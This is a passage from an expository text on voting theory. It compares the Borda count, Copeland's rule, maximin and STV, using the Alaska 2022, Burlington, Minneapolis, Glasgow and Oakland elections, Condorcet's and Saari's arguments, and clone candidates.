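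These ballots fit a common political pattern, often called a centre squeeze. Suppose A stands on the left, C in the centre and B on the right. Voters on each wing rank C second, so nobody ranks C last, and C beats A with the help of B's voters and B with the help of A's. But C has the fewest first preferences.

In a three-way race, the Borda count always elects a Condorcet winner C whom nobody ranks last. If c of the n voters rank C first, C gets n + c points. If a voters rank A first, A gets 2a points from them, at most c from C's supporters, and none from B's supporters, who all rank C second. Since C beats A head to head, a is less than half of n, so A's total is below n + c. The same argument applies to B.

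On left–right ballots like these, when the Borda count passes over the Condorcet winner, it can do so only by favouring the centre. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ACB and two rank them CBA. A has a majority of first places, so A is the Condorcet winner and wins under STV. But the Borda count elects C, the centre candidate, by 7 points to A's 6.

### Alaska, August 2022

In August 2022, Alaska held its first statewide election under STV, a special election to replace US Representative Don Young, who had died in office. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, compiled the ballots from the state's published records, leaving out write-in candidates. A ballot that ranks two of the three candidates also determines who comes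 last, so there are only nine kinds of ballot.

| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Nobody second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,053 went to Palin, 15,467 went to Peltola and 11,290 left the count. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026.

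The table also gives the two contests that the official count never held. Everyone who ranked Begich first preferred him to Peltola, and so did the Palin voters who put him second:

Begich over Peltola: 53,810 + 34,049 = 87,859

Peltola over Begich: 75,799 + 3,652 = 79,451

The same method gives Begich 101,217 votes against Palin's 63,618. Begich was therefore the Condorcet winner, and Palin, who reached the last round, was the Condorcet loser.

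| Rule | Begich | Peltola | Palin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (2, 1, 0) | 189,076 | 170,717 | 149,644 | Begich |
| Copeland's rule | 2 | 1 | 0 | Begich |
| Maximin (margin of worst defeat) | no defeat | 8,408 | 37,599 | Begich |
| STV (last round) | eliminated | 91,266 | 86,026 | Peltola |

The Borda totals give no points to candidates a voter left unranked. Begich also wins, by wider margins, under the averaged and modified methods of scoring truncated ballots.

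A later survey of American elections by Graham-Squire and McCune reports a different result for Begich against Peltola, 93,052 to 79,558. Those figures must be wrong, because they add up to more than the number of voters who ranked at least one of the two. The survey's own ballot table gives 87,888 to 79,446, which is within a few dozen votes of the result above. The difference comes from ambiguity about how the state processed some ballots.

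Begich's lead over Peltola leaves out the 21,272 people who ranked only Palin. About 70 per cent of them would have had to prefer Peltola to overturn it. Among Palin voters who named a second choice, 90 per cent named Begich, so he would very probably still have been the Condorcet winner if everyone had ranked all the candidates.

STV passed over the Condorcet winner because the count used only 42,520 of the 132,273 second choices that voters named, those on Begich's ballots. The official results did not report the others. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, points out that nobody could identify the Condorcet winner until the state released its record of individual ballots. Clelland adds that when a broadly acceptable candidate is eliminated early, the finalists are often the more polarising candidates with the most committed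 supporters.

Palin called the voting method "crazy", and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called it a scam to rig elections. Graham-Squire and McCune reject the charge but accept that the election displayed many of STV's known weaknesses, including the odd effects of changing or removing some of Palin's ballots. They blame a close contest and unusual politics, in which a majority of Alaskans seemed to want a Republican but a majority didn't want Palin. They note that if Begich had won, Peltola's supporters would have protested that she had far more first-place votes. The same three candidates ran again in November, with a fourth who got less than 2 per cent of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner, and STV elected her.

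### Burlington, 2009

Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one earlier American case, the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. RCVis' *2009 Burlington mayoral election* gives the first count as 2,951 votes for Kurt Wright (Republican), 2,585 for Bob Kiss (Progressive, the sitting mayor), 2,063 for Andy Montroll (Democrat) and 1,306 for Dan Smith (independent). After Smith and the minor candidates were eliminated, Wright had 3,297 votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright by about 250 votes.

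Most voters who ranked a second choice among these three chose Montroll, both among Kiss's voters (2,043, against 371 for Wright) and among Wright's (1,513, against 495 for Kiss). *Instant Runoff Voting* (Gierzynski 2024), a critical assessment of the system, gives the head-to-head results. Montroll beat Kiss 4,067–3,477 and Wright 4,597–3,668, and would have beaten every other candidate. Copeland's rule and maximin would therefore have elected him. So would the Borda count applied to the last three candidates, with 8,664 points for Montroll, 7,791 for Kiss and 7,732 for Wright.

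Supporters and critics of the result both appealed to majority rule. FairVote's *Burlington Holds Second Highly Successful Instant Runoff Voting Election* argues that the method protects majority rule because the least popular candidate cannot win, and that each ballot in the last round counted for the finalist it ranked higher. Gierzynski replies that a majority preferred Montroll to Kiss, the winner. Both descriptions are accurate, since most voters who ranked either finalist preferred Kiss to Wright, but most who ranked Montroll or Kiss preferred Montroll. Burlington repealed the method after this election.

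### Condorcet's 81 voters

In both American elections, the Borda count would have chosen the same winner as Copeland's rule and maximin. But it can reject a candidate who beats every rival, as Condorcet's essay showed with the election that Barnett summarises. Condorcet, who introduced Borda only as a "celebrated Geometer", praised the points method as very simple before giving this example.

| Voters | Ballot |
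|---|---|
| 30 | ABC |
| 1 | ACB |
| 29 | BAC |
| 10 | BCA |
| 10 | CAB |
| 1 | CBA |

A beats B 41–40 and C 60–21, so A is the Condorcet winner. Borda elects B, with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33, because B beats C by a wider margin (69–12) than A does. STV elects A. C has 11 first places and drops out, and 10 of those ballots go to A, who wins 41–40.

Changing the steps between places doesn't help A. Merlin, Tataru and Valognes (2000), in *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles*, count the places. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, and B has 39 first places and 31 second places. If a first place earns 1 point, a second place s and a last place 0, then

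B's score − A's score = (39 + 31s) − (31 + 39s) = 8(1 − s)

B is ahead whenever a second place is worth less than a first place. If they are worth the same, A and B tie.

The Borda result depends on where voters rank C relative to A and B. A ballot puts the higher-ranked of A and B one point ahead of the other if they are adjacent, and two points ahead if C is between them. Ten voters rank B first, C second and A third, while only one ranks A first, C second and B third. Without the extra points from these ballots, A would be one point ahead of B.

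For three candidates in general, suppose A is the Condorcet winner. Comparing the sums of the margins shows that B has a higher Borda score than A exactly when

margin of B over C − margin of A over C > 2 × (margin of A over B)

Here the left side is 57 − 39 = 18 and the right side is 2. Since A's margins are both positive, the condition also requires B to beat C, so C is the Condorcet loser. The Borda count passes over A, who beats B narrowly, because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does.

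Even a candidate with a majority of first places can lose this way, as the five-voter example with A and C showed. The earlier threshold, more than (m − 1)/m of the first places with m candidates, rules this out, but it assumes that one rival has all the other first places. Borda also derived a version for a divided opposition. Suppose A has y of the n first places and the strongest rival, B, has z. In the worst case, A comes last wherever it isn't first, and B comes second wherever it isn't first. A then has y(m − 1) points, and B has z(m − 1) + (n − z)(m − 2), which simplifies to z + n(m − 2). So A is certain to win if

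y > (z + n(m − 2))/(m − 1)

Under the Borda count, a majority favourite is safer when the opposition is divided. With three candidates and 100 voters, A needs 67 first places to be sure of winning if B has all the others, but only 61 if B has 20 and C has 19.

The Borda count and STV can also both pass over the Condorcet winner in the same election. *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari 1999) gives an example with 114 voters: 33 ABC, 25 BAC, 14 BCA, 25 CAB and 17 CBA. A beats each rival 58–56, so Copeland's rule and maximin elect A. B wins the Borda count with 128 points to A's 116 and C's 98. C has the most first places, with 42 to B's 39 and A's 33, and would win under plurality. Under STV, A is eliminated and B beats C 72–42.

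### Condorcet's case: votes as judgements

The usual argument for electing the Condorcet winner is that electing anyone else overrules a majority who prefer the Condorcet winner to the candidate elected. Condorcet had a further reason, which was that he treated a vote as a judgement, true or false, about which candidate would best serve the common good. A voter who casts the ballot ABC asserts that A is better than B, that A is better than C and that B is better than C. Condorcet's basic case assumed that voters were equally well informed, acted in good faith and did not influence one another.

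If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about which of two candidates is better, and voters make their errors independently, then by Condorcet's jury theorem the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. A Condorcet winner has majority support against every other candidate.

With more than two candidates, however, this reasoning can also support the Borda count. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, explains that the two sides have different goals. One is to find the ranking of all the candidates that is most likely to be correct. That ranking agrees with the most pairwise votes and puts the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. The other goal is to find the single candidate most likely to be the best, which is the Borda winner if voters are only slightly better than a coin toss.

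Condorcet's 81 ballots show how the answers differ. They contain 243 pairwise votes, three from each voter. Suppose each pairwise vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all six rankings were equally likely before anyone voted. Each additional vote that agrees with a ranking then multiplies that ranking's probability by p/(1 − p).

| Ranking | Pairwise votes that agree with it | Best candidate |
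|---|---|---|
| ABC | 170 | A |
| ACB | 113 | A |
| BAC | 169 | B |
| BCA | 130 | B |

The most likely ranking is ABC, which leads BAC by one vote. But the chance that B is the best candidate is the sum of the probabilities of BAC and BCA, and the chance that A is the best is the sum for ABC and ACB. BCA has much more support than ACB, so B is more likely than A to be the best when p is close to one half. Once p is above about 51.5 per cent, ABC's one-vote lead over BAC outweighs the difference between BCA and ACB, and A is more likely to be the best.

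Condorcet's argument favours the Condorcet winner unless the voters are barely reliable. But it applies only if the election has a correct answer and voters make independent errors. Followers of the same party or newspaper tend to make the same errors, and many voters vote for their own interests rather than trying to identify the best candidate for everyone.

### Saari's case: ballots that should cancel

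The mathematician Donald Saari defends the Borda count by arguing that some groups of ballots should cancel out. The three ballots ABC, BCA and CAB put each candidate first once, second once and last once. Saari argues that together they give no reason to prefer any candidate, so adding or removing all three shouldn't affect the result. Doing so never changes the Borda winner, but it can change who wins a head-to-head count, because two of the three voters prefer A to B.

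Saari applies this idea to Condorcet's 81 voters and concludes that B should win. The argument is easiest to follow with whole ballots:

| Ballots | Prefer A to B | Prefer B to A |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sets of ABC, BCA and CAB | 20 | 10 |
| One set of ACB, CBA and BAC | 1 | 2 |
| The rest: 20 ABC and 28 BAC | 20 | 28 |
| All 81 | 41 | 40 |

If the sets cancel, the remaining 48 ballots all rank C last and favour B over A by 28–20. A is the Condorcet winner only because of ballots that Saari thinks should have no effect. He therefore reads Condorcet's example as evidence against electing the Condorcet winner.

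Saari also argues that head-to-head counts go wrong because they discard the fact that every real voter has a consistent ranking. Suppose two irrational voters have circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and a third has all three preferences reversed. Their pairwise results are exactly the same 2–1 results that three voters with the ordinary rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce, so pairwise totals cannot distinguish the two groups.

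Someone who supports A can answer that the 33 voters in the cancelled sets prefer A to B by 21 to 12, and would vote that way if C had never stood. Cancelling their ballots lets the order of all three candidates decide a contest between two of them. Pierre Daunou, a French politician and historian, made a similar objection to the Borda count two centuries ago, in a passage that the Mathematical Association of America translates. He complained that the comparison between two candidates varies with the number of their competitors and the places those competitors get.

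Risse replies that Saari's objection applies to combining the winners of separate pairwise votes, which can produce a cycle, but not to choosing the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which always produces a ranking. This answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't settle whether the sets should cancel. Risse concludes that both approaches are reasonable and that neither side has an argument the other must accept.

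Saari also thinks that two ballots with opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, should cancel out. This principle favours the Borda count over every other scoring rule and counts against STV, whose winner changed when such pairs were added to the nine-voter election. It gives no reason to prefer the Borda count to Copeland's rule or maximin, because opposite ballots also cancel out in head-to-head margins.

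### The majority-rule defence of STV

Defenders of STV can accept that majorities should decide contests between two candidates but deny that every voter should take part in every contest. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) develop this idea in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*. Two of the four authors work for FairVote.

They start from STV's ranking of the candidates, in reverse order of elimination. To compare two candidates, they ignore everyone who finished below both of them. A ballot counts in the comparison only if one of the two is its highest-ranked remaining candidate. In Alaska, this gives:

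| Contest | Voters who count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola against Palin | everyone who ranked either | 91,266–86,026 |
| Peltola against Begich | those who ranked one of them first | 75,799–53,810 |
| Palin against Begich | those who ranked one of them first | 58,973–53,810 |

Hyman and colleagues call this requirement the core support criterion and prove that only STV satisfies it. The candidate ranked last must have the fewest first-place votes, and STV eliminates that candidate first. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining candidates.

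They justify excluding some voters by appealing to freedom of association, which includes the freedom not to associate. Party primaries, for instance, often let only members choose the party's candidate. On this view, Peltola's voters should not help choose between the two Republicans, Begich and Palin. Likewise, voters who opposed Donald Trump could choose between Peltola and Begich without interference from Palin's voters. Begich's voters could reasonably help decide between Peltola and Palin because they seemed more willing to support another candidate: 79 per cent of them ranked a second candidate, compared with 69 per cent of Peltola's voters and 64 per cent of Palin's.

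If the people who ranked a Republican first had held a primary by first choices, Palin would have won it and then lost to Peltola, the same result as under STV. Unlike a primary, which chooses a party's candidate, this election chose the representative of everyone in Alaska, including the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked Begich above Peltola. Under the core support criterion, their preference between those two doesn't count because Palin had more first places than Begich.

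The proof that only STV meets the criterion adds little support for STV, because the criterion uses STV's own ranking to decide which ballots count. The case for STV therefore depends on the political argument for excluding the voters whose ballots don't count. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that this argument relies on information that ranked ballots don't contain, and they recommend STV over electing the Condorcet winner only in some circumstances. An STV count leaves out the same ballots whether or not those circumstances hold, so it treats rival parties the same way as groups of people who merely have different favourites.

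## Elections in which the majorities form a cycle

Copeland's rule and maximin agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner. When the majorities form a cycle, nothing holds them together any longer, and three candidates are enough to set all four rules at odds. Suppose 17 voters cast these ballots:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 8 | ABC |
| 4 | BCA |
| 2 | CAB |
| 3 | CBA |

A beats B 10–7, B beats C 12–5, and C beats A 9–8.

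| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland's rule (wins) | 1 | 1 | 1 | three-way tie |
| Maximin (lowest support) | 8 | 7 | 5 | A |
| Borda count | 18 | 19 | 14 | B |
| STV, first round | 8 | 4 | 5 | B drops out |
| STV, last round | 8 | – | 9 | C |

STV elects C, the candidate with the largest majority against them. Twelve voters prefer B to C, but eight of them rank the candidates ABC, and STV never counts their preference for B over C because A stays in the race to the end.

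### The sizes of the three majorities

Let x be the margin of A over B, y the margin of B over C, and z the margin of C over A, all positive. In the example they are 3, 7 and 1. Each candidate has one win and one loss.

| Candidate | Win | Loss | Sum of margins (Borda) | Worst margin (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | z | x − z | −z |
| B | y | x | y − x | −x |
| C | z | y | z − y | −y |

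In a three-candidate cycle, each candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. The Borda count elects the candidate whose margin of victory most exceeds their margin of defeat, while maximin elects the candidate with the smallest margin of defeat. Copeland's rule counts wins and losses without their margins, so all three candidates tie.

Suppose z is the smallest of the three margins, so that A is the maximin winner. C cannot win the Borda count, because its win is smaller than its loss and its sum is therefore negative. That leaves B, whose sum is larger than A's exactly when y − x is greater than x − z, or

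y + z > 2x

So the Borda count also elects A if A's margin over B is larger than the average of the other two margins, and elects B if it is smaller. In the example, A beats B by 3 and the other two margins, 7 and 1, average 4, so B wins. If A's margin over B is the largest of the three, the two rules agree. The condition for B to win is the earlier inequality for a Condorcet winner who loses the Borda count, except that A's margin over C is now −z, which is negative.

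The match between the two inequalities suggests that the cycle isn't what makes Borda and maximin disagree, and Saari's cancelling argument confirms this here. The 17 ballots contain two balanced sets of ABC, BCA and CAB, and three opposite pairs of ABC and CBA. Removing all of these leaves five ballots, three ABC and two BCA, with no cycle and a majority of first places for A. Yet the Borda count still elects B, by 7 points to A's 6, and maximin still elects A. The rules disagree because A beats B narrowly while B beats C by a wide margin.

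In a three-candidate cycle, the STV winner depends on who has the fewest first places and is eliminated. Each candidate loses head to head to exactly one rival, so the winner is the candidate who would have lost to the one eliminated. In the example, B would beat C, but B is eliminated and C wins. The margins don't determine who is eliminated, because adding a pair of opposite ballots such as ABC and CBA leaves every margin unchanged but gives A and C one more first place each. Any of the three candidates can therefore win under STV with the same three margins. Maximin, Borda and STV elect three different candidates, as they do here, only if y + z is greater than 2x and B has the fewest first places.

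### Rules that give the same answer as maximin

A rule that elects the Condorcet winner needs a backup for cycles. Some supporters of STV see this as a drawback because many of the proposed backups are hard to explain. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) reply in *Stable Voting* that electing the candidate with the smallest loss is simpler than STV. They also ask whether a complicated backup that is rarely used is worse than a complicated count that many elections need.

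With three candidates, the choice of backup matters less than the number of proposals suggests. Brandt and colleagues show that six well-known rules then always elect the same candidates as maximin. Three of them work with the majorities directly:

- Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from the largest to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. In the example it accepts B over C and A over B, then skips C over A.
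- Split cycle discards the smallest majority in every cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten.
- Beat path, also called the Schulze method, compares chains of wins by their weakest link. C beats A by 1, but A reaches C through B by a chain whose weakest link is 3.

The other three rules measure how far each candidate is from being a clear winner. John Kemeny's rule finds the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, counted the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates on the ballots that would make a candidate the Condorcet winner. Peyton Young counted the fewest ballots that would have to be removed to get the same result.

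| Rule | Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | pairwise votes that agree with the best ranking headed by the candidate | **30** | 28 | 24 |
| Dodgson | swaps needed | **1** | 2 | 4 |
| Young | ballots to remove | **2** | 4 | 8 |

All six lead to A. In a three-candidate cycle each candidate has only one loss, so different ways of measuring how much change would undo it give the same order. With four or more candidates, a candidate can have several losses, and the rules can elect different candidates. They still seem to agree often in practice. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) compared maximin, ranked pairs and beat path on 16 political elections without a Condorcet winner, most of them for Scottish councils. Apart from ties, the three rules elected the same candidate every time.

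Even Borda scores can lead to the maximin winner if we use them to eliminate candidates rather than to pick the winner. Nanson's rule removes everyone at or below the average score. In the 17-voter election the average is 17, so C is eliminated with 14, and A then beats B 10–7. Brandt and colleagues show that with three candidates Nanson's rule always chooses from among the maximin winners. If A alone has the smallest loss, A's sum in the table of margins is positive, so A survives the first round, and C's sum is negative, so C is eliminated. If B also survives, it then loses to A.

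The main alternative to this group is Duncan Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Here it elects B. The choice between A and B therefore depends on whether B's 12–5 win over C is a reason to overrule the ten voters who prefer A to B.

### Which tables of margins can occur

One can choose margins such as 3, 7 and 1 first and then find ballots that produce them, without searching through possible elections. With complete ballots, the only restriction is that the margins must be all odd or all even. In 1953 David McGarvey proved that every pattern of head-to-head wins, losses and ties comes from some profile. In 1987 Bernard Debord extended the result to the sizes of the wins, showing that every table of margins that meets this restriction comes from some profile.

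The proof is a recipe, which *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) sets out in full. Suppose there are five candidates, and A should beat B by 2 while every other contest is tied. Two ballots do this:

ABCDE and EDCAB

Both ballots rank A above B but disagree about every other pair of candidates. For example, C is below A and B on one ballot and above them on the other, and the order of C, D and E is reversed. Three copies of the two ballots make A's margin over B 6 instead of 2. Margins add up when ballots are pooled, so one can build a table of even margins one contest at a time.

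If the margins in the table are all odd, the construction can start with any single ballot, which gives every contest a margin of 1. The difference between each of these margins and the desired one is even, so pairs of ballots can supply it.

The construction for the margins 3, 7 and 1 starts with one ballot that ranks the candidates ABC. With this ballot alone, A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 1, but the cycle requires C to beat A.

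| Still needed | Pair of ballots | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 more for A over B | ABC, CAB | 1 |
| 6 more for B over C | BCA, ABC | 3 |
| 2 more for C over A | CAB, BCA | 1 |

With the first ballot, this makes eleven: five ABC, four BCA and two CAB. Maximin elects A and the Borda count elects B, as intended. But STV also elects A, because C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A then beats B 7–4. Adding three ABC ballots and three CBA ballots produces the 17-voter profile. These ballots form opposite pairs, so they don't change the margins, but they give A and C three more first places each. B then has the fewest and is eliminated, and C wins under STV.

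The theorem lets anyone studying Copeland's rule, maximin or the Borda count work with a table of margins, knowing that some set of ballots produces it. It doesn't show how likely those ballots are, and the construction can require many of them. McGarvey's version uses two voters for each pair of candidates, so it needs 20 voters for five candidates and 90 for ten.

Far fewer voters are often enough if only the pattern of wins matters. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, September 2026) showed that five voters can produce every possible pattern without ties among up to twelve candidates. Earlier work had put the limit for three voters at seven candidates. For any fixed number of voters, some patterns become impossible once there are enough candidates. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan found patterns among 22 candidates that no five ballots can produce.

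### Building the nine-voter election

The same method, with one change that saves ballots, produces the nine-voter election. In its table of margins, A must have the most wins, B the largest sum and C the smallest worst loss. The construction starts from the ballot DACBE, which already gives the right margin in four of the ten contests. The other six margins must change by 2 or 4. Changing them one contest at a time would take nine pairs of ballots, for a total of 19 ballots including the first.

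Fewer ballots are needed because one pair of ballots can agree on several comparisons at once. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, state which sets of comparisons are possible, using a result that Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller published in 1941. First, if both ballots rank A above B and B above C, they must also both rank A above C. Second, there must be a consistent way to order all the pairs on which they disagree, since one ballot will follow that order and the other will reverse it. Both conditions hold, for example, when the ballots agree only that one candidate is above several others, or when the agreed comparisons have no candidate in common.

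Four pairs then do the work of nine:

| Pair of ballots | What both voters agree on |
|---|---|
| ACDBE, ECBAD | A above D, C above D, C above B |
| DCBEA, BAECD | B above A, B above E |
| DECBA, BAECD | B above A, E above C |
| ADCBE, BECAD | A above D, B above E |

Every agreement adds 2 to a margin. Two agreements place B above A, giving B a margin of 4. DACBE ranks A above B, which reduces the margin to 3, matching the 6–3 result in the pairwise table. Two agreements also place B above E, and DACBE adds 1, so B beats E by 5, or 7–2.

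Three rules now pick their intended winners, but D must still win under STV, which depends on the order of the other candidates within each pair of ballots. DECBA and BAECD agree only on B above A and E above C. Moving D from the ends to the middle gives ECDBA and BADEC, which agree on the same two comparisons, so the pairwise table and the other three winners would not change. But D would have only two first places, level with A and E. After C was eliminated, B would win if the tie-break removed D, and D would win otherwise. Keeping D at the top of DECBA avoids the tie.

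Three of the nine ballots, ACDBE, BAECD and DECBA, are enough to give every contest the same winner as before, now always by 2–1. Copeland's rule still elects A. The Borda count also elects A, with 7 points to 6 each for B, C and D, and 5 for E. Maximin ties all five candidates. When every majority is the same size, a candidate's sum of margins is that size multiplied by wins minus losses, so Borda and Copeland must agree.

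### Minneapolis, 2021

*The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) describes the first American political election known to have had no Condorcet winner. The city used STV to fill one council seat. After the count eliminated two weak candidates, three remained: Yusra Arab, a Democrat; Cam Gordon, the sitting Green member; and Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist.

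| First choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Worlobah second | Neither rival ranked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 | 3,236 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 | 2,800 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 | 2,879 |

These ballots give the following results:

- Arab beats Gordon 4,324–4,099, a margin of 225.
- Gordon beats Worlobah 3,708–3,635, a margin of 73.
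- Worlobah beats Arab 4,056–4,037, a margin of 19.

Gordon had the fewest votes of the three, 79 behind Worlobah, and was eliminated. Worlobah then beat Arab by 19 votes and took the seat. Gordon would have beaten Worlobah head-to-head, because in a three-candidate cycle the eliminated candidate is always the one who would have beaten the winner.

Maximin elects Arab when losses are measured by margins, because Arab's only loss is the smallest of the three in the cycle. Ding and colleagues point out that it elects Worlobah when losses are measured by winning votes. Arab also has the largest winning margin in the cycle, over Gordon, so the Borda count must also elect Arab when only these three candidates are counted. With all five candidates included, Fox and Bruyns found that Arab wins under every version of the Borda count they tested, and leads Gordon by 949 points under the averaged version.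 Copeland's rule ties Arab, Gordon and Worlobah, because each beats one of the other two and both weak candidates.

The counted ballots form a cycle, but the voters' full preferences may not have. Of the voters who ranked Arab above the other two, 1,572 gave no order between Gordon and Worlobah. If they preferred Worlobah by a margin of more than 73 votes, Worlobah was the true Condorcet winner. If instead the 822 voters who ranked Gordon highest of the three and gave no order between Arab and Worlobah preferred Arab by more than 19, Arab was. Minneapolis lets voters rank only three candidates, so some of these voters may have had a preference they could not record.

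### Glasgow, 2007, and Oakland, 2022

Glasgow's Govan ward elected four councillors from eleven candidates by multi-seat STV in 2007. Holliday and Pacuit used the ballots to find out who would have won under single-winner rules. Stephen Dornan, John Flanagan and Allison Hunter each beat the other eight candidates head to head, but formed a cycle among themselves, in which Dornan beat Flanagan by 602 votes, Flanagan beat Hunter by 86, and Hunter beat Dornan by 21.

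One-seat STV elects Hunter, who also had the most first places. Flanagan would have beaten Hunter in a run-off between the two candidates with the most first places. Maximin by margins elects Dornan. So does the Borda count applied to these three alone, because Dornan's margin over Flanagan is by far the largest. Copeland's rule ties the three, with nine wins each.

In both elections, the large majority belonged to the candidate with the smallest loss, which is why Borda and maximin agreed. A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, went the other way. The candidates were Mike Hutchinson, Nick Resnick and Pecolia Manigo, and the ballot table that Fox and Bruyns give leads to these margins:

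| Election | Margins in the cycle | Maximin | Borda count | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Arab over Gordon 225, Gordon over Worlobah 73, Worlobah over Arab 19 | Arab | Arab | Worlobah |
| Glasgow | Dornan over Flanagan 602, Flanagan over Hunter 86, Hunter over Dornan 21 | Dornan | Dornan (these three only) | Hunter |
| Oakland | Hutchinson over Resnick 256, Resnick over Manigo 599, Manigo over Hutchinson 48 | Hutchinson | Resnick | Hutchinson |

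Hutchinson has the smallest loss, but his win of 256 is below the average of 599 and 48, about 324, so by the inequality for three candidates the Borda winner must be Resnick. Fox and Bruyns report that Resnick wins under four of their five versions. The other version, the modified count, elects Hutchinson. It gives a candidate fewer points from voters who rank no one else.

STV also elected Hutchinson. Manigo, the only candidate who beat him head to head, was eliminated with 37 fewer first-place votes than Hutchinson. The county first announced Resnick as the winner, but according to Todd and Volić it then found a mistake in how its software had run the STV count, and Hutchinson won by 256 votes.

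Todd and Volić report slightly different margins for the cycle, 299, 557 and 46, probably because they treated some irregular ballots differently. Maximin and STV still elect Hutchinson. Under the Borda count, Resnick's margins then sum to 258 and Hutchinson's to 253, so the Borda count would also have elected Hutchinson if two voters had moved Hutchinson from just below Resnick to just above.

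## Adding, removing and duplicating candidates

None of the four rules elects E in the nine-voter election. If E withdraws and every voter keeps the other four candidates in the same order, the result still changes under two of the rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner with E | Winner without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 14 | 13 | **15** | 12 | B | C |
| Copeland's rule | **2** | 1 | **2** | 1 | A | A and C tie |
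| Maximin | 3 | 3 | **4** | 3 | C | C |
| STV, last round | – | 4 | – | **5** | D | D |

When E is removed, each candidate loses the Borda points it earned by being ranked above E. B loses 7 points, A and D lose 5 each, and C loses 4, so B falls from first place to third. Under Copeland's rule, A, B and D each lose a win. C had lost to E, so its score stays at 2, and A's falls to 2 as well.

Maximin still elects C, because E's withdrawal doesn't change any remaining candidate's worst result. A, B and D had their worst results against candidates other than E, and C's 4–5 loss to E was no worse than its 4–5 loss to A. Under STV, the withdrawal affects only the ballot ECBAD. That ballot now starts with C, who still has the fewest votes and drops out, so it goes to B as before and the rest of the count doesn't change.

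Losing candidates can affect the result under maximin and STV. The next table repeats the exercise for each candidate in turn.

| Who withdraws | Borda count | Copeland's rule | Maximin | STV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | B | A | C | D |
| A | C | C and D tie | C and D tie | D |
| B | A | A | A | A |
| C | B | A, B and D tie | B | D |
| D | B | A and B tie | C | B |
| E | C | A and C tie | C | D |

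B loses under both maximin and STV, but if B withdraws, A wins under both. Without B, A is the Condorcet winner and therefore wins under maximin. Under STV, the two BAECD ballots count for A from the start.

Any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates stand must sometimes change its winner when a losing candidate withdraws. Suppose a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If the rule elects A, B's withdrawal makes C the winner. If it elects B, C's withdrawal makes A the winner, and if it elects C, A's withdrawal makes B the winner. All four rules follow the majority between two candidates, so this can happen under any of them.

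The four rules differ when there is a Condorcet winner, who remains the Condorcet winner if any other candidate withdraws. Copeland's rule and maximin therefore keep electing the same person. Under STV the winner may change, as in Alaska, where Begich would have won if Palin hadn't stood. The winner may also change under the Borda count, even if the candidate added or removed is just a weaker copy of another candidate.

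### Clones

*Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) begins with a school election for class treasurer. Tideman, then 12, was standing against a girl named Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman got 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) mentions a similar tactic in party politics. A Republican operative recruited drifters and homeless people to stand for the Green Party, and admitted that they might take votes from the Democrats.

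Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to one another, with nobody else between them or level with any of them. The group must have at least two members and must leave out at least one candidate. Tideman calls a rule independent of clones if removing one member of such a group never changes

- whether the winner comes from the group, or
- whether any particular candidate outside the group wins.

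The rule may still pick a different member of the group. Plurality fails this test. If everyone who voted for Michelle or Charlotte ranked the other second, the two were clones, and Michelle would have won 23–13 without Charlotte.

### The Borda count rewards clones

If three voters rank A above B and two rank B above A, A wins the Borda count by 3 points to 2. If B′ then enters and every voter ranks it just below B, the ballots become three ABB′ and two BB′A. B now wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B′'s 2, even though a majority still ranks A first.

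The clone gives B an extra point on all five ballots, but gives A an extra point only on the three that rank A above B. In general, if every voter ranks k clones directly below x, then x gains kn points and a rival y gains k × N(y,x). With complete ballots,

x's gain on y = k × N(x,y)

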